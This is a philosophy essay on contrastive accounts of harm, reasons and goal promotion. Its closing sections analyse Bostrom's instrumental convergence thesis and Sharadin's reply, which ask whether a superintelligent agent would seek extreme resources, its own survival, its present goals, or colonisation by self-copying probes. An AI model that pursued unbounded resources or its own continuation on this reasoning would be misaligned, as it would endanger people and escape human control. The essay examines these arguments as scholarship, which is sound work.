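The two cases are even harder to reconcile if the agent in the first one pushes 1. Nine out of ten people then survive in both cases, and in both the agent could have saved one more. Yet pushing 1 seems bad and rescuing nine people seems good. The obvious explanation is that pushing 0 would have required no sacrifice from her, while going back for the tenth person would have been dangerous. So we seem to compare the act with the best option in the first case and with a much less demanding option in the second. A formula that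 always uses the best option as the comparison, or always uses what the agent would have done instead, can't make both comparisons.

### Good compared with what?

Norcross (1997), in *Good and bad actions*, concluded that we can judge actions only as better or worse than possible alternatives, and Norcross (2005), in *Harming In Context*, addresses harm. On his view, one act is better than another to the extent that the world containing it is better from the time of the choice onwards. Pushing 9 is one life better than pushing nothing and nine lives worse than pushing 0, and there is no further fact about whether it is good.

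Norcross imagines that the businessman Ross Perot gives $1,000 to help the homeless in Dallas, while Norcross himself gives $100. Surprisingly, this view implies that, strictly speaking, Perot's donation can't be a better act than Norcross's, because an act can be better or worse only than something else the same person could have done.

Norcross prefers to treat claims that an act is good or harmful as shorthand, though he doesn't find it especially implausible that all such claims are mistaken. "That was a good act" means that it was better than the appropriate alternative, and "that act harmed her" means that it left her worse off than the appropriate alternative would have. The context of the conversation determines which alternative is appropriate, much as in Snedegar's theory of reasons.

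In most conversations, we would compare Perot's donation with giving nothing and call it good. But suppose he never gives more than $1,000 a month and had planned to spend this month's money on finishing a dam for a drought-stricken village in Somalia. He makes the donation instead, so the dam takes another month to finish and twenty children die of dehydration. Knowing all this, we may well say that he did something bad if we have just been discussing the dam, but we may say that he did something good if we have been discussing how rarely he gives anything.

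Norcross gives a similar example about harm. His father's will leaves him half the estate. Without a will, he would have inherited everything, and he had plans for the money, so the will harmed him. But he has been a terrible son and deserved nothing, so the will benefited him. Norcross argues that these claims don't contradict each other if people make them in different conversations, just as "today is a good day" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday.

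Speakers can't make an alternative appropriate just by talking about it. Norcross imagines that Ben arrives late to meet friends who have spent hours discussing how wonderful it would be if he had Spiderman's powers. Ben explains that his grandmother fell, and that traffic delayed him for over an hour on his way to help her up. His friends reply that he harmed her, because he could have swung between buildings and reached her much sooner. Norcross suggests that we can reject this comparison because Ben can't swing between buildings. But he gives no general account of how context selects the alternative.

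Sinnott-Armstrong has pressed Norcross on this point. If an agent rescues seven people from a fire, one person may call the act good while another calls it bad because she could have rescued ten. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that the two differ over what we can reasonably expect of someone in a fire. He compares them to two people who agree on a basketball player's height but not on whether he is tall for a basketball player. This explains how they can disagree, but it doesn't show which alternative to use. They can still agree that rescuing seven was better than rescuing six and worse than rescuing eight.

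### Did the act really do any harm?

Many people will feel that these comparisons don't answer their question. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, points out that most of us care whether other people have harmed us, and try not to harm them. Courts also have to decide whether one person has injured another. He thinks these concerns require a definite answer about whether a particular act harmed a particular person.

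Eggleston agrees that we shouldn't compare an act with what the agent would have done instead. In an example of Norcross's, a violent basketball coach chokes a philosopher, but would have torn her arms off if he hadn't been to anger-management classes. This comparison implies that he benefited her by choking her, which is absurd. Eggleston defends two other baselines, in which the agent is inactive or absent.

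The dispute centres on a version of Button Pusher with a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99. If the agent does nothing, a victim will suffer agony. Button 99 reduces his pain very slightly, each lower number reduces it a little more, and 0 prevents it altogether. The agent pushes 99. On either of Eggleston's baselines, she has benefited the victim, which Norcross finds unacceptable. Eggleston accepts that she has given him a real though tiny benefit, but says she deserves severe criticism because she could so easily have done more.

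Eggleston supports this by reversing the case. Vincent will enjoy extreme pleasure if Angela does nothing. She pushes button 99, which reduces his pleasure slightly, though she could have pushed button 0, which would have left him with none. Suppose the first agent harmed her victim because he ended up in agony when she could have spared him all of it. By the same reasoning, Angela must have benefited Vincent, because he ended up with great pleasure when she could have left him with none. But she seems to have harmed him slightly.

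This is a good objection to judging an act by what follows it, but not to Norcross's account. Doing nothing is the best thing Angela could do for Vincent, and it is easy, so it is the natural comparison. Pushing 99 leaves him slightly worse off than doing nothing would, so it harms him on Norcross's account too.

Eggleston also objects that, if Norcross is right, someone could truthfully say, "Yesterday I called the act a harming, and that was true, but the act was not a harming." Norcross replies that we can say the same sort of thing with "here". If I said "it happened here" yesterday in another town, I spoke truly, even though it didn't happen *here*. Eggleston doubts that competent speakers could have failed to notice that "harm" works like this. Norcross answers that many people once thought standards of politeness were universal, and now accept that they vary.

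In his most persuasive reply, he asks why the answer should matter. Once we know what each of the hundred buttons does, and that they are all equally easy to push, we know that pushing 99 was a terrible choice. If Eggleston then tells us that it *really* benefited the victim, we have no reason to think better of it.

Norcross also points out that Eggleston's two baselines can give different results. Suppose another person was nearby and left only because the agent arrived. If the agent had never come, this person would have pushed 0. Pushing 99 then benefits the victim compared with the agent's inactivity, but harms him enormously compared with her absence. The same happens with the two doctors if the colleague goes home after seeing the first doctor at the bedside. Treating the patient is worth ten years compared with standing by, but nothing compared with never having come.

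Norcross's reply works better for someone deciding what to do than for someone seeking compensation afterwards. A court awarding a sum of money needs a single comparison that doesn't depend on what the lawyers have been talking about. But the court can adopt a rule for choosing the comparison, as long as the rule suits the purpose of compensation. Victims can then get a definite legal answer even if every underlying fact about harm is comparative.

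### A goal need not be good

Much of this argument also applies to promoting a goal, because it depends on how the options compare and not on what makes one better than another. If we know the value of each option, or how well each fits a goal, we can subtract one number from another without choosing a baseline. But the two sets of numbers can point in opposite directions. Suppose the agent with ten buttons cares only about killing as many people as possible, and we measure fit by the share of the ten who die:

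| Comparison | Difference in lives saved | Difference in fit with her goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing 9 rather than nothing | +1 | −0.1 |
| Pushing 9 rather than 0 | −9 | +0.9 |
| Pushing 0 rather than nothing | +10 | −1 |

If someone's goal is harmful, whatever promotes it makes the outcome worse. So an act can serve somebody's goal without improving the world, and when we say that an act has instrumental value, we may mean that it improves the world or only that it serves somebody's goal.

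This also affects how we choose the contrast. Norcross says that our moral concerns help determine the appropriate alternative, and that we compare pushing 9 with pushing 0 because we don't accept deaths that anyone could easily prevent. Those concerns don't determine which alternative to use when we ask what promotes the goal of killing people. That depends on the agent's options, or on what the person asking wants to know.

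A goal can also conflict with good results when there is nothing wrong with the goal. Norcross compares everything that follows from each act, but an act promotes a goal if it does better in one respect. If Perot wants to help the homeless in Dallas, giving them the $1,000 rather than spending it on the dam promotes his goal, but it leads to the deaths of twenty children.

The accounts also treat chance differently. Norcross compares actual outcomes, so buying a losing lottery ticket rather than keeping the dollar makes things slightly worse for the buyer, even though it promoted her goal of getting $100. A consequentialist could get closer to Sharadin and Dellsén's account by comparing expected values, calculated in the same way as expected fit. But buying the ticket might still be worse than keeping the dollar. If the ticket costs $1 and gives her a 0.5% chance of $100, buying it promotes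 her goal if she would otherwise have no chance of getting $100, but she loses 50 cents on average.

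## Does the contrast add anything to a ranking of the options?

Sharadin and Dellsén give each act a single number, its expected fit with the goal. This can make contrastive claims look redundant, because the numbers already determine how any two acts compare. Similarly, once we measure the heights of 30 children, we can work out who is taller in each of the 435 pairs.

The same is true of Bertie's training programmes. "Sporadic training rather than no training promotes finishing the marathon" means only that his chance of finishing is higher with sporadic training (0.20) than with none (0.001). Because these comparisons are between numbers, they are transitive and don't depend on what other options he has. If somebody offers Bertie a personal coach, his chance of finishing is still 0.199 higher with sporadic training than with none.

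If finishing is Bertie's only goal, he can choose whatever is at the top of the ranking. Elson calls the corresponding view about probabilities Ranking Probabilism. An agent with one goal can use it to work out what she has most and least reason to do and how any two of her options compare. If Bertie also wants to spend time with his family, he also needs to know how large the gaps between the options are, but he can get those by subtraction.

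### What the contrastivist still gains

A contrastivist can agree with all of this. On her view, the ranking contains every fact about what promotes a goal, and we use "promotes" to compare two places in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with the basketball player Chris Paul, who is taller than most of his family but shorter than most professional players. We could know everyone's exact height and still not know whether "Chris Paul is tall" is true, because that depends on whom the speaker is comparing him with. Few people would think there is a further fact about whether he is tall compared with nobody in particular.

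You also can't tell from the ranking alone what people mean when they talk about reasons and obligations, or which conclusions they can draw. The encyclopedia article illustrates this with Ross's Paradox. Suppose you have promised to mail a letter, so you ought to mail it. Mailing it entails mailing it or burning it. On a plausible principle of logic, if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it entails. So you ought to mail the letter or burn it, and you could apparently meet that obligation by burning it.

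Contrastivists reply that the argument changes the set of alternatives halfway through. The premise is that you ought to mail the letter, given a set of alternatives that might also include burning it, leaving it on the table and giving it back. "Mail it or burn it" can't belong to that set, because the alternatives in a set must exclude one another. So the conclusion is about a different set and doesn't follow from the premise.

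The article adds that the conclusion is very plausibly false. That is less clear, because if you would certainly mail the letter rather than burn it, "mail it or burn it" has as good a result as mailing it. But contrastivists can explain why the argument fails without assuming that its conclusion is false.

Contrastivists also need a ranking. Snedegar uses one to connect the reasons in different sets of alternatives, and according to the encyclopedia article, so do contrastivists who address the same problem for "ought". The rival to contrastivism is therefore a theory on which the ranking also has a point where promoting the goal begins, not the ranking itself.

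### Elson's baseline

Elson thinks we could stop at the ranking, but only as a last resort, because we would then have nothing to say about which acts an agent has *some* reason to do. To find where promotion begins, he starts with the agent's "ability set", which contains everything she can do at the time, including doing nothing. If the goal is equally probable whatever she does, she is "causally impotent" and can't promote it. For example, someone who isn't in London has no influence over whether the next person to order soup there will order minestrone.

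Like Lin and Fischer, Elson therefore denies that anyone can promote an outcome that is certain whatever she does. On his view, if Smith would die of old age this century anyway, shooting him today doesn't promote his being dead by the end of the century. Elson admits that his view is less intuitive if everything the agent could do would help cause the outcome. But he replies that anything we do now is plausibly part of the causal chain that leads to the heat death of the universe, and pacing around his room doesn't seem to promote that outcome.

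If the agent's options differ in the chance they give the goal, one natural baseline is the average of those chances. Elson considers this baseline and rejects it. Rhys can buy any number of raffle tickets from 0 to 500, so the average chance of winning is 0.5, and by this baseline he would promote his goal only if he bought more than 250.

The average also depends on how we count the options. Suppose I can give you £100, £20 or £1 to spend on a lottery with 100 tickets at £1 each. Your chance of winning is 1, 0.2 or 0.01, and the average is about 0.40, so giving you £20 doesn't promote your winning. But if I have enough change to make up the £1 in five ways, and we count each as a separate option, the average falls to about 0.18, so giving you £20 does promote your winning.

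Elson's own account, Minimal Probabilism, avoids both problems:

φ promotes G if and only if there is some act ψ that the agent can do such that pr(G | φ) > pr(G | ψ).

This makes the agent's least promising option the baseline. If φ gives the goal a better chance than some other act, it also gives it a better chance than the worst act. The converse holds because the worst act is itself one of the alternatives. So every act promotes the goal except the worst one, or those tied for worst.

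The account handles the earlier cases well. Austin promotes his goal by doing nothing, and Bertie promotes his by training sporadically, because each had a worse option. Julie promotes nothing by pushing her button, since she gets what she wants either way. Lin had asked whether there was any chance that Debbie would press button C, but Elson thinks we should ask whether she *can* press it. If she can, pressing A promotes her goal, however unlikely she was to press C, but if C is locked in a glass case, pressing A doesn't promote her goal.

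Elson argues that this undercuts contrastivism, whose main motivation is that every fixed baseline seems to fail. But we can also state Minimal Probabilism in contrastive terms, as the claim that an act promotes a goal outright if and only if doing it rather than *at least one* available alternative promotes the goal. A contrastivist can therefore define Elson's notion and agree with him about when it applies. Elson and the contrastivist disagree about whether we should use it to decide what an agent has a reason to do.

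### Better than something, or better than everything?

Elson's baseline is so low that it produces many reasons. He imagines having $10,000 and wanting to have $20,000 in ten years. The table gives the chance of success for each of his five options.

| Option | Chance of having $20,000 | Better than some alternative | Better than every alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest all the money | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
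| Put it all in a savings account | 0.30 | Yes | No |
| Do nothing | 0.10 | Yes | No |
| Give half of it to charity | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| Give all of it to charity | 0.01 | No | No |

On Elson's account, the desire for $20,000 is a reason for every option that is better than *some* alternative. It is therefore a reason to give away $5,000, even though that halves the chance of success compared with doing nothing. Snedegar requires the option to be better than *every* alternative, so relative to all five options, the desire is a reason only to invest. Elson and Snedegar agree about reasons against options, and both find one against every option except investing.

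Elson defends the reason to give half away by pointing out that doing so would be less foolish than giving everything away. If there are no reasons against acts, only a reason for giving half could explain this difference. If there are reasons against acts, we could say instead that the reason against giving everything is stronger than the reason against giving half. Elson finds this explanation attractive but thinks it needs a higher baseline, such as doing nothing, which would bring back the problems with such baselines.

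He also tries to make the reason easier to notice by adding a second goal. Suppose the agent badly wants to be on the donor list of his college, which is a charity. Giving half and giving everything both get him onto the list, while the other three options don't. If being on the list matters enough to him, he should choose between the two donations, and his desire for $20,000 then clearly favours giving half.

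This seems right, but it doesn't show that he had an outright reason to give half. The second goal rules out the three options that keep all the money, so he is choosing only between two donations. A contrastivist already accepts that the desire for $20,000 is a reason to give half *rather than everything*. The example shows why this can be useful to know even when neither option is the best way to get rich.

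Snedegar's main objection to the "some alternative" reading is that a fact could then count both for and against an act because of the same goal. Elson thinks this is sometimes true. Suppose you want the strongest coffee you can find. There is weak coffee in the bathroom, fairly strong filter coffee in the study and very strong espresso in the kitchen. If you ask whether to go to the study, I could cite the filter coffee as a reason to go, given the weak coffee in the bathroom, or as a reason not to go, given the espresso in the kitchen.

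Elson says that the filter coffee counts for going to the study given some background facts and against going given others. He thinks it can't count both ways given the same minimal background, meaning the smallest set of facts that lets it count in one direction. But the background fact that makes it a reason for going is about a worse option, and the one that makes it a reason against going is about a better option. A contrastivist would say that it is a reason to go to the study rather than the bathroom, and a reason against going there when the alternative is the kitchen. The two descriptions seem to differ little, except that the contrastive one is shorter.

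Elson has a better case against the "every alternative" reading. If Rhys can buy all 500 tickets, Snedegar's definition implies that he has no reason to buy 499, although this would almost certainly win him the bike. Elson thinks Snedegar has confused having some reason to do something with having most reason to do it. He also finds it odd that the definition makes reasons against acts so common when reasons for them are so rare.

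On either reading, "there is a reason to do it" isn't very helpful to someone with one goal. On the "some alternative" reading, it means the option isn't one of the worst, and on the "every alternative" reading, it means the option is the single best. On both readings, whether there is a reason can also change when the options do. If Elson could burn the money, and so have no chance of $20,000, he would acquire a reason to give it all to charity. If a better investment came along, then on Snedegar's definition Elson would lose his reason to choose the original one out of everything he could do. In both cases, choosing the original investment rather than saving would still raise his chance of success by 0.40. If we want a claim that doesn't change with the other options, we should use the contrastive one.

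### Regret theory

In all these examples, each act has a number before we compare it with anything. In regret theory, which economists and decision theorists developed in the 1980s, an act's number depends on the alternatives. Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) starts from evidence that people don't always maximise expected utility when they choose between uncertain sums of money. Bell suggests that someone may care about more than the money she ends up with. She may also regret her choice if she discovers that another would have been better, and be willing to give up some money to avoid that regret. How she feels about winning $2 could then depend on whether her other option would have paid $1 or $3.

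Loomes and Sugden proposed a similar theory in the same year. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue describe regret theory as having two functions. One, u, gives the utility of each outcome. The other, Q, takes the difference between the utilities of two outcomes and captures the effect of regret. For two acts φ and ψ:

the agent prefers φ to ψ if and only if Σ pr(s) × Q(u(φ, s) − u(ψ, s)) > 0

Here s is a possible state of the world, and u(φ, s) is the utility of φ's outcome for the agent in that state. For each state, we take the difference in utility between the two acts and apply Q to it. We then weight each result by the probability of the state and add them up. Q(−d) is always −Q(d), so whatever counts in favour of one act counts equally against the other. The theory gives the same answers as expected utility if Q leaves every difference unchanged, but it may give different ones if large differences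 count for disproportionately more than small ones.

For example, suppose someone will draw a ball that is equally likely to be red, white or blue, and we can choose between three bets. The payoffs are in dollars, and we treat each dollar as one unit of utility.

| Bet | Red | White | Blue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| c | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Now let Q cube each difference. The three states are equally likely, so we can leave out the probabilities and just add the cubes.

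| Comparison | Differences | Cubed differences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a minus b | −1, −1, 2 | −1, −1, 8 | 6 |
| b minus c | −1, 2, −1 | −1, 8, −1 | 6 |
| c minus a | 2, −1, −1 | 8, −1, −1 | 6 |

So a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 6. For example, bet a pays $1 less than b if the ball is red or white, and $2 more if it is blue. The two $1 losses count for 2 in total, while the $2 gain counts for 8.

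No ranking can represent these preferences. If each bet had a number, a's would have to be greater than b's, b's greater than c's and c's greater than a's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* describes Leonard Savage's theorem that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain constraints, we can give every act a single number, its expected utility, so that she prefers whichever act has the higher number. Sugden's *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* (1993) derives a form of regret theory for choices between two acts. Its constraints are similar to Savage's, but some are stronger and they don't include transitivity.

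Expected fit can't produce such a cycle. It depends only on how likely each outcome is and how well it fits the goal, and each bet gives the same one in three chance of each prize, $1, $2 and $3, so the three bets must tie. Regret theory can distinguish between them because it also depends on how their payoffs compare for each colour of ball.

We could also use this information in a contrastive account of promotion, on which φ rather than ψ promotes a goal if φ is more likely than not to bring the agent closer to it than ψ would. If the goal is to have as much money as possible, b then beats a, because it pays more for two of the three colours. Similarly, c beats b and a beats c, which gives us another cycle, in the opposite direction from the one we got by cubing the differences. On an account like this, "rather than" would add something that no ranking could provide, but we would have to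 accept that promotion can be cyclic.

### What is wrong with a cycle?

A cycle doesn't tell an agent what to choose, because whichever of the three bets she picks, she prefers one of the others.

The money-pump argument is meant to show something stronger, that her preferences could ruin her. Suppose she cubes the differences and already has bet b. She prefers a to b, so she should be willing to pay a trader a cent to exchange b for a. She should then pay another cent to exchange a for c, and a third to exchange c for b. (A cent is too little to reverse any of these preferences.) She now has the bet she started with and is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the exchanges.

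In reply, Loomes and Sugden generalise regret theory to choices among more than two actions in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987). They show that, on their version, nobody with such preferences gets stuck in an endless cycle or loses all her money to the pump.

A reply of this kind might score each bet against both of the others. Bet a beats b by 6 and loses to c by 6, so its total is 0, and b and c also total 0. If the agent knows that she can have any of the three, she is indifferent between them and has no reason to pay for an exchange. She prefers a to b only when c isn't available. But an agent who doesn't know that further offers are coming could still pay for an exchange or two before she realises what is happening.

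The reply also has a theoretical drawback, since it makes the agent's preference for a over b depend on whether she could have c. Bertie's sporadic training, by contrast, was better than no training regardless of the other options. If we applied the reply to promotion, even a claim like "a rather than b promotes the goal" would be incomplete until we listed the other options.

The money-pump argument is about preferences, but it also matters for promotion if promoting a goal gives an agent a reason to act. If promotion were cyclic, the agent would have a reason to make each exchange, and reasons would violate Snedegar's transitivity constraint.

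### Can "better than" be intransitive?

Some philosophers think we should accept cycles when we compare the value of whole outcomes. Snedegar's book applies contrastivism to this debate. Lillehammer explains that it offers a way to make sense of intransitivity in the relation "more reason than", but not in that of being a reason.

The book's chapter on intransitivity discusses two problems that Derek Parfit made famous, the Repugnant Conclusion and the Mere Addition Paradox. We can illustrate the paradox with three populations:

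- **A** has 100 people, each with a welfare of 10.
- **A+** has the same 100 people at 10, and another 100 people at 4, whose lives are worth living.
- **B** has 200 people, each at 8.

A+ seems at least as good as A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living. B seems better than A+, because it has more total welfare and no inequality. By transitivity, B should then be better than A. But many people think B is worse, because everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A. If we accept that B is better and keep repeating these steps, we reach the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than A.

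The chapter also considers whether the importance of an objective can depend on the contrast. Equality, for example, might matter little when we compare A+ with A, but a lot when we compare A+ with B. Each objective could then give a consistent ranking of the three populations, while our overall comparisons formed a cycle because the weights changed between comparisons. Lillehammer reports that Snedegar doesn't settle whether contrastivism should extend to objectives in this way.

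Value may be transitive even if it depends on the alternatives. Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that this kind of dependence, on its most plausible interpretations, is necessary but not sufficient for intransitivity. The three bets show why it isn't sufficient. When we scored each bet against the other two, the scores depended on which bets were available, but they still ranked the bets consistently, as a three-way tie.

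In *Sources of Transitivity*, Muñoz argues that "better than" can be intransitive even if values never change, as long as they have several dimensions that don't simply add up. He suggests that we should explain every supposed case of intransitivity this way, including the Repugnant Conclusion. The bets also fit this explanation if we treat the three colours as dimensions. What a bet pays for each colour is the same in every comparison, and the cycle comes from cubing the differences before adding them. If Muñoz is right, intransitivity is no evidence that the importance of an objective changes with the contrast, but we still can't replace the comparisons with a ranking.

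Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, argues that these cycles are impossible. He responds to arguments by Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin that use a long series of experiences, starting with a short period of agony. Each later pain is slightly milder but lasts much longer, and it seems worse than the one before. The series ends with a mild ache that lasts for an extremely long time, yet the short agony seems worse than that ache. Nebel constructs similar series that combine good and bad experiences. In these, anyone who rejects transitivity must say that something good is worse than something that isn't good, or else deny that anything is good. Nebel concludes that we should reject Rachels and Temkin's arguments.

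This objection doesn't apply to promotion as contrastivists understand it. It is powerful if some experiences are good outright, as a pleasant evening with friends surely is. But contrastivists deny that any act promotes a goal outright, so they can't be forced to say that an act that promotes the goal does worse than one that doesn't. If they want promotion to be transitive, they have to measure it in a way that makes it transitive, as Sharadin and Dellsén do by giving each act one number.

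## Does gaining extreme resources promote almost any goal?

If no act promotes a goal outright, we should be wary of the claim that one kind of act promotes nearly every goal. The best-known claim of this sort is about highly intelligent machines. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends two theses about them. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. An agent could be superb at all of these and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi.

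Bostrom thinks we can predict some things about an agent even if we don't know its goals, because of his instrumental convergence thesis. It says that some things are convergent instrumental values, meaning that getting them would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for many different goals and in many situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

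Bostrom argues that an extremely wide range of goals would give a superintelligent "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals, a reason to acquire resources without limit. He calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a machine would need only modest resources because it lacks the human desire for comfort or status. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, such as faster computers, backup systems or defences. It could also gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe after only one successful launch, using von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves. Bostrom grants that his conclusion may not hold for agents that lack such technology or that compete with others as powerful as themselves.

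### Sharadin's version of the argument

Philosophers have often argued that people have certain reasons whatever they happen to want. Sharadin mentions John Rawls, who thought that everyone has a reason to want "primary goods", which are useful for almost any plan of life. On one reading of Kant, we all have a reason to want a world where people sometimes help each other, because any of us may need help. These conclusions are reassuring, but Bostrom uses the same kind of argument to reach a frightening one. Sharadin reconstructs it as follows:

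1. There is an instrumental reason for a superintelligent agent to act to gain extreme resources if and only if, and because, this would promote one of its goals.
2. Acting to gain extreme resources would promote a superintelligent agent's goals, almost whatever they are.
3. So there is an instrumental reason for almost any superintelligent agent to act to gain extreme resources.

The argument is valid, and Sharadin accepts its first premise, promotionalism about instrumental reasons. He also accepts that the conclusion would be worrying, since an agent that gained extreme resources might leave too little for people. The dispute is therefore about the second premise.

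Gaining extreme resources seems to promote almost any goal. Sharadin notes that if you have more energy than you can use, you can sell it and spend the money on whatever you do need. But he thinks we need to know what promoting a goal is, rather than rely on intuition, when the conclusion might lead us to stop building such machines or to build a bunker.

His second premise is stronger than Bostrom's official thesis in one respect, because it covers almost all goals rather than a "wide range" of them. A claim can be true of a wide range of goals and still be false of many others. The stronger wording is still fair to Bostrom, who introduces the thesis by saying that some objectives are useful for "almost any final goal".

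### Brett's dinner

On a contrastive account, the second premise is incomplete because it leaves out what the agent would do instead. Sharadin shows why this matters with an argument about a man called Brett. Cooking and eating people rather than poison would promote almost any goal Brett has, because he is more likely to achieve it if he doesn't poison himself. The argument's conclusion is that Brett therefore has an instrumental reason to cook and eat people.

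The argument gives us no reason to avoid Brett, even though its conclusion makes him sound like a monster. Poison appears in the premise but is missing from the conclusion. We may conclude only that Brett, like anyone else who needs to eat, has a reason to cook and eat people *rather than poison*. This should worry us only if we expect those to be his only choices.

Sharadin restates Bostrom's argument with the contrast included, using ψ for whatever the agent could do instead:

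1. There is an instrumental reason for a superintelligent agent to act to gain extreme resources rather than ψ if and only if, and because, this would promote one of its goals.
2. Acting to gain extreme resources rather than ψ would promote its goals, almost whatever they are.
3. So there is an instrumental reason for almost any such agent to act to gain extreme resources rather than ψ.

Bostrom's argument is frightening only if some ψ makes the second line true and the third line dangerous. Sharadin doubts that Bostrom can find one.

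Elson's account, which lets acts promote goals outright, reaches a similar result in a different way. On this account, an act promotes a goal if it outranks at least one of the agent's other options. Gaining extreme resources will nearly always outrank some option, such as destroying everything the agent owns, so Bostrom's original premise and conclusion are both true on Elson's view. Sharadin mentions a referee's suggestion that the view also undermines Bostrom's case, because gaining extreme resources won't usually outrank everything else an agent can do, but Elson's view doesn't require that.

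Brett then has an outright reason to cook and eat people too, as long as he is able to cook and eat poison. If reasons are this easy to have, it isn't alarming to learn that an agent has one. So Sharadin's criticism doesn't depend on contrastivism, since someone who believes in outright reasons can make the same point by asking how extreme resources compare with the agent's *better* options.

### Extreme resources rather than what?

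Sharadin considers two ways of filling in ψ. The first is gaining no resources. He finds it very plausible that gaining extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal. But this gives an agent a reason to gain extreme resources only when the alternative is having none, and he thinks such situations are rare.

Gaining extreme resources can also be compared with gaining moderate resources. If people are safe only when an agent stops at a moderate level, an agent with a reason to gain extreme resources instead would be dangerous in many situations. But Sharadin argues that many goals don't provide this reason. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, he is just as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million. This is an easy goal, because moderate resources are enough to achieve it. A humble goal is one that extreme resources would defeat, such as belonging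 to the middle class.

The table adds a third goal for comparison. The probabilities of success are made up.

| Goal | No resources | Moderate resources | Extreme resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a stick of gum | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Belong to the middle class | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Build a bridge across a wide strait | 0 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Gaining extreme rather than moderate resources promotes only the bridge. It makes no difference to buying the gum, unless a fortune would make the purchase very slightly more certain, and it prevents the agent from belonging to the middle class. Gaining extreme resources rather than none doesn't promote that humble goal either, because neither a billionaire nor a pauper is middle class. Sharadin can allow for this exception by saying "almost" any goal, but if humble goals were common, even the comparison with having no resources would fail to support Bostrom's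 premise.

A short result in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) helps explain both kinds of exception. Let Π₁ be the set of plans an agent could follow with moderate resources and Π₂ the set it could follow with extreme resources. If every plan in Π₁ is also in Π₂, works just as well as before and costs nothing extra to keep available, then

sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁

where V(π) is the expected value of following plan π, and "sup" picks out the highest value that the plans reach or approach. In other words, extra options can't make the agent's best option worse. But the two sides can be equal, as they are for the gum, and promotion requires an actual improvement. The middle-class goal breaks one of the conditions. Living on a moderate income with moderate savings is no longer a plan that a billionaire can follow, at least until she has given most of her money away.

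Bostrom's argument would be no stronger if we measured promotion by fit alone. Sharadin argues that a world where the agent has extreme resources fits a goal no better unless the goal itself involves having them. Someone who wants gum and has a million dollars is no closer to having gum after getting another dollar.

This argument proves less than the one about probability, because fit alone already gave the wrong result for the lottery ticket. A warehouse full of computers may not resemble a finished count of sand any more closely, but it could make finishing the count more likely. Expected fit accounts for this, so it is the fairer test, and it gives the same results as the table if each goal is all-or-nothing. Whether extreme resources promote a goal more than moderate ones still depends on the goal.

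Easy and humble goals show that gaining extreme rather than moderate resources doesn't promote *every* goal. They refute the claim about *almost* every goal only if there are enough of them. What share of possible goals favours great resources is a separate question, and Sharadin thinks Bostrom has to answer it, since Bostrom claims to reach his conclusion without knowing anything about what the agent wants.

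### Which options would the agent have?

Sharadin thinks a choice between extreme resources and none is one very specific situation, while Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of situations. Sharadin is surely right that the choice is unusual. An agent that could seize a continent could normally seize a province and stop there. More capable agents tend to have more options, so they should face this choice less often than we do. And once an agent can gain moderate resources instead, knowing that extreme resources are better than none doesn't help it decide whether to gain extreme resources.

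Sharadin suggests we could even prevent the choice from arising by giving every agent, human or artificial, a basic income that guarantees it moderate resources. He argues that if superintelligent agents really were a threat to humanity whatever they wanted, we shouldn't be able to remove the threat so easily. He isn't proposing the income as a safety policy.

Guaranteeing the agent an income is a good reply to anyone who argues only that extreme resources are better than nothing. But the agent will then have at least moderate resources whatever it does, so the relevant comparison is between moderate and extreme resources. The bridge builder's chance of success is still 0.01 with the income and 0.90 with extreme resources, so it has almost as much to gain as before. The gum buyer has nothing more to gain, but it was never much of a threat if it could earn a dollar. The income makes the greatest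 difference to an agent that has an easy goal and no harmless way of getting the little it needs.

The word "moderate" also raises a difficulty, because Sharadin's argument requires a moderate amount to be both enough for the goal and safe for people. A dollar meets both conditions for someone who wants gum, but no income meets both for an agent whose goal takes a planet's worth of material. A guarantee at any fixed level will therefore satisfy some agents but not others.

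Bostrom compares extreme resources with moderate ones when he rejects the idea that a superintelligence would stop at "some modest level" of resources. His premise looks easy to prove if the alternative is gaining nothing, but he needs to show that extreme resources promote almost any goal better than moderate ones do.

An agent may also be unable to settle for a moderate amount in some cases. Bostrom points out that an agent which starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach. An agent that expects this might think that claiming a modest amount now would eventually leave it with nothing. It would then face something close to a choice between extreme resources and none, although competition would also make extreme resources harder to get.

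His probes raise a different problem. If launching a self-copying probe takes the same effort whether it visits one star or a billion, the agent can gain extreme resources with no extra effort, and might even have to do more work to make the probe stop. The agent could still choose moderate resources, but that would no longer save effort.

Which choices matter also depends on what each choice leads to. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, in which the agent chooses among branches partly for the later choices they allow. Gaining moderate resources now and keeping the chance to gain more is a different branch from gaining moderate resources and giving up that chance. An agent that doesn't yet know how much it will need may prefer the first, even if it would be happy to end up with a moderate amount.

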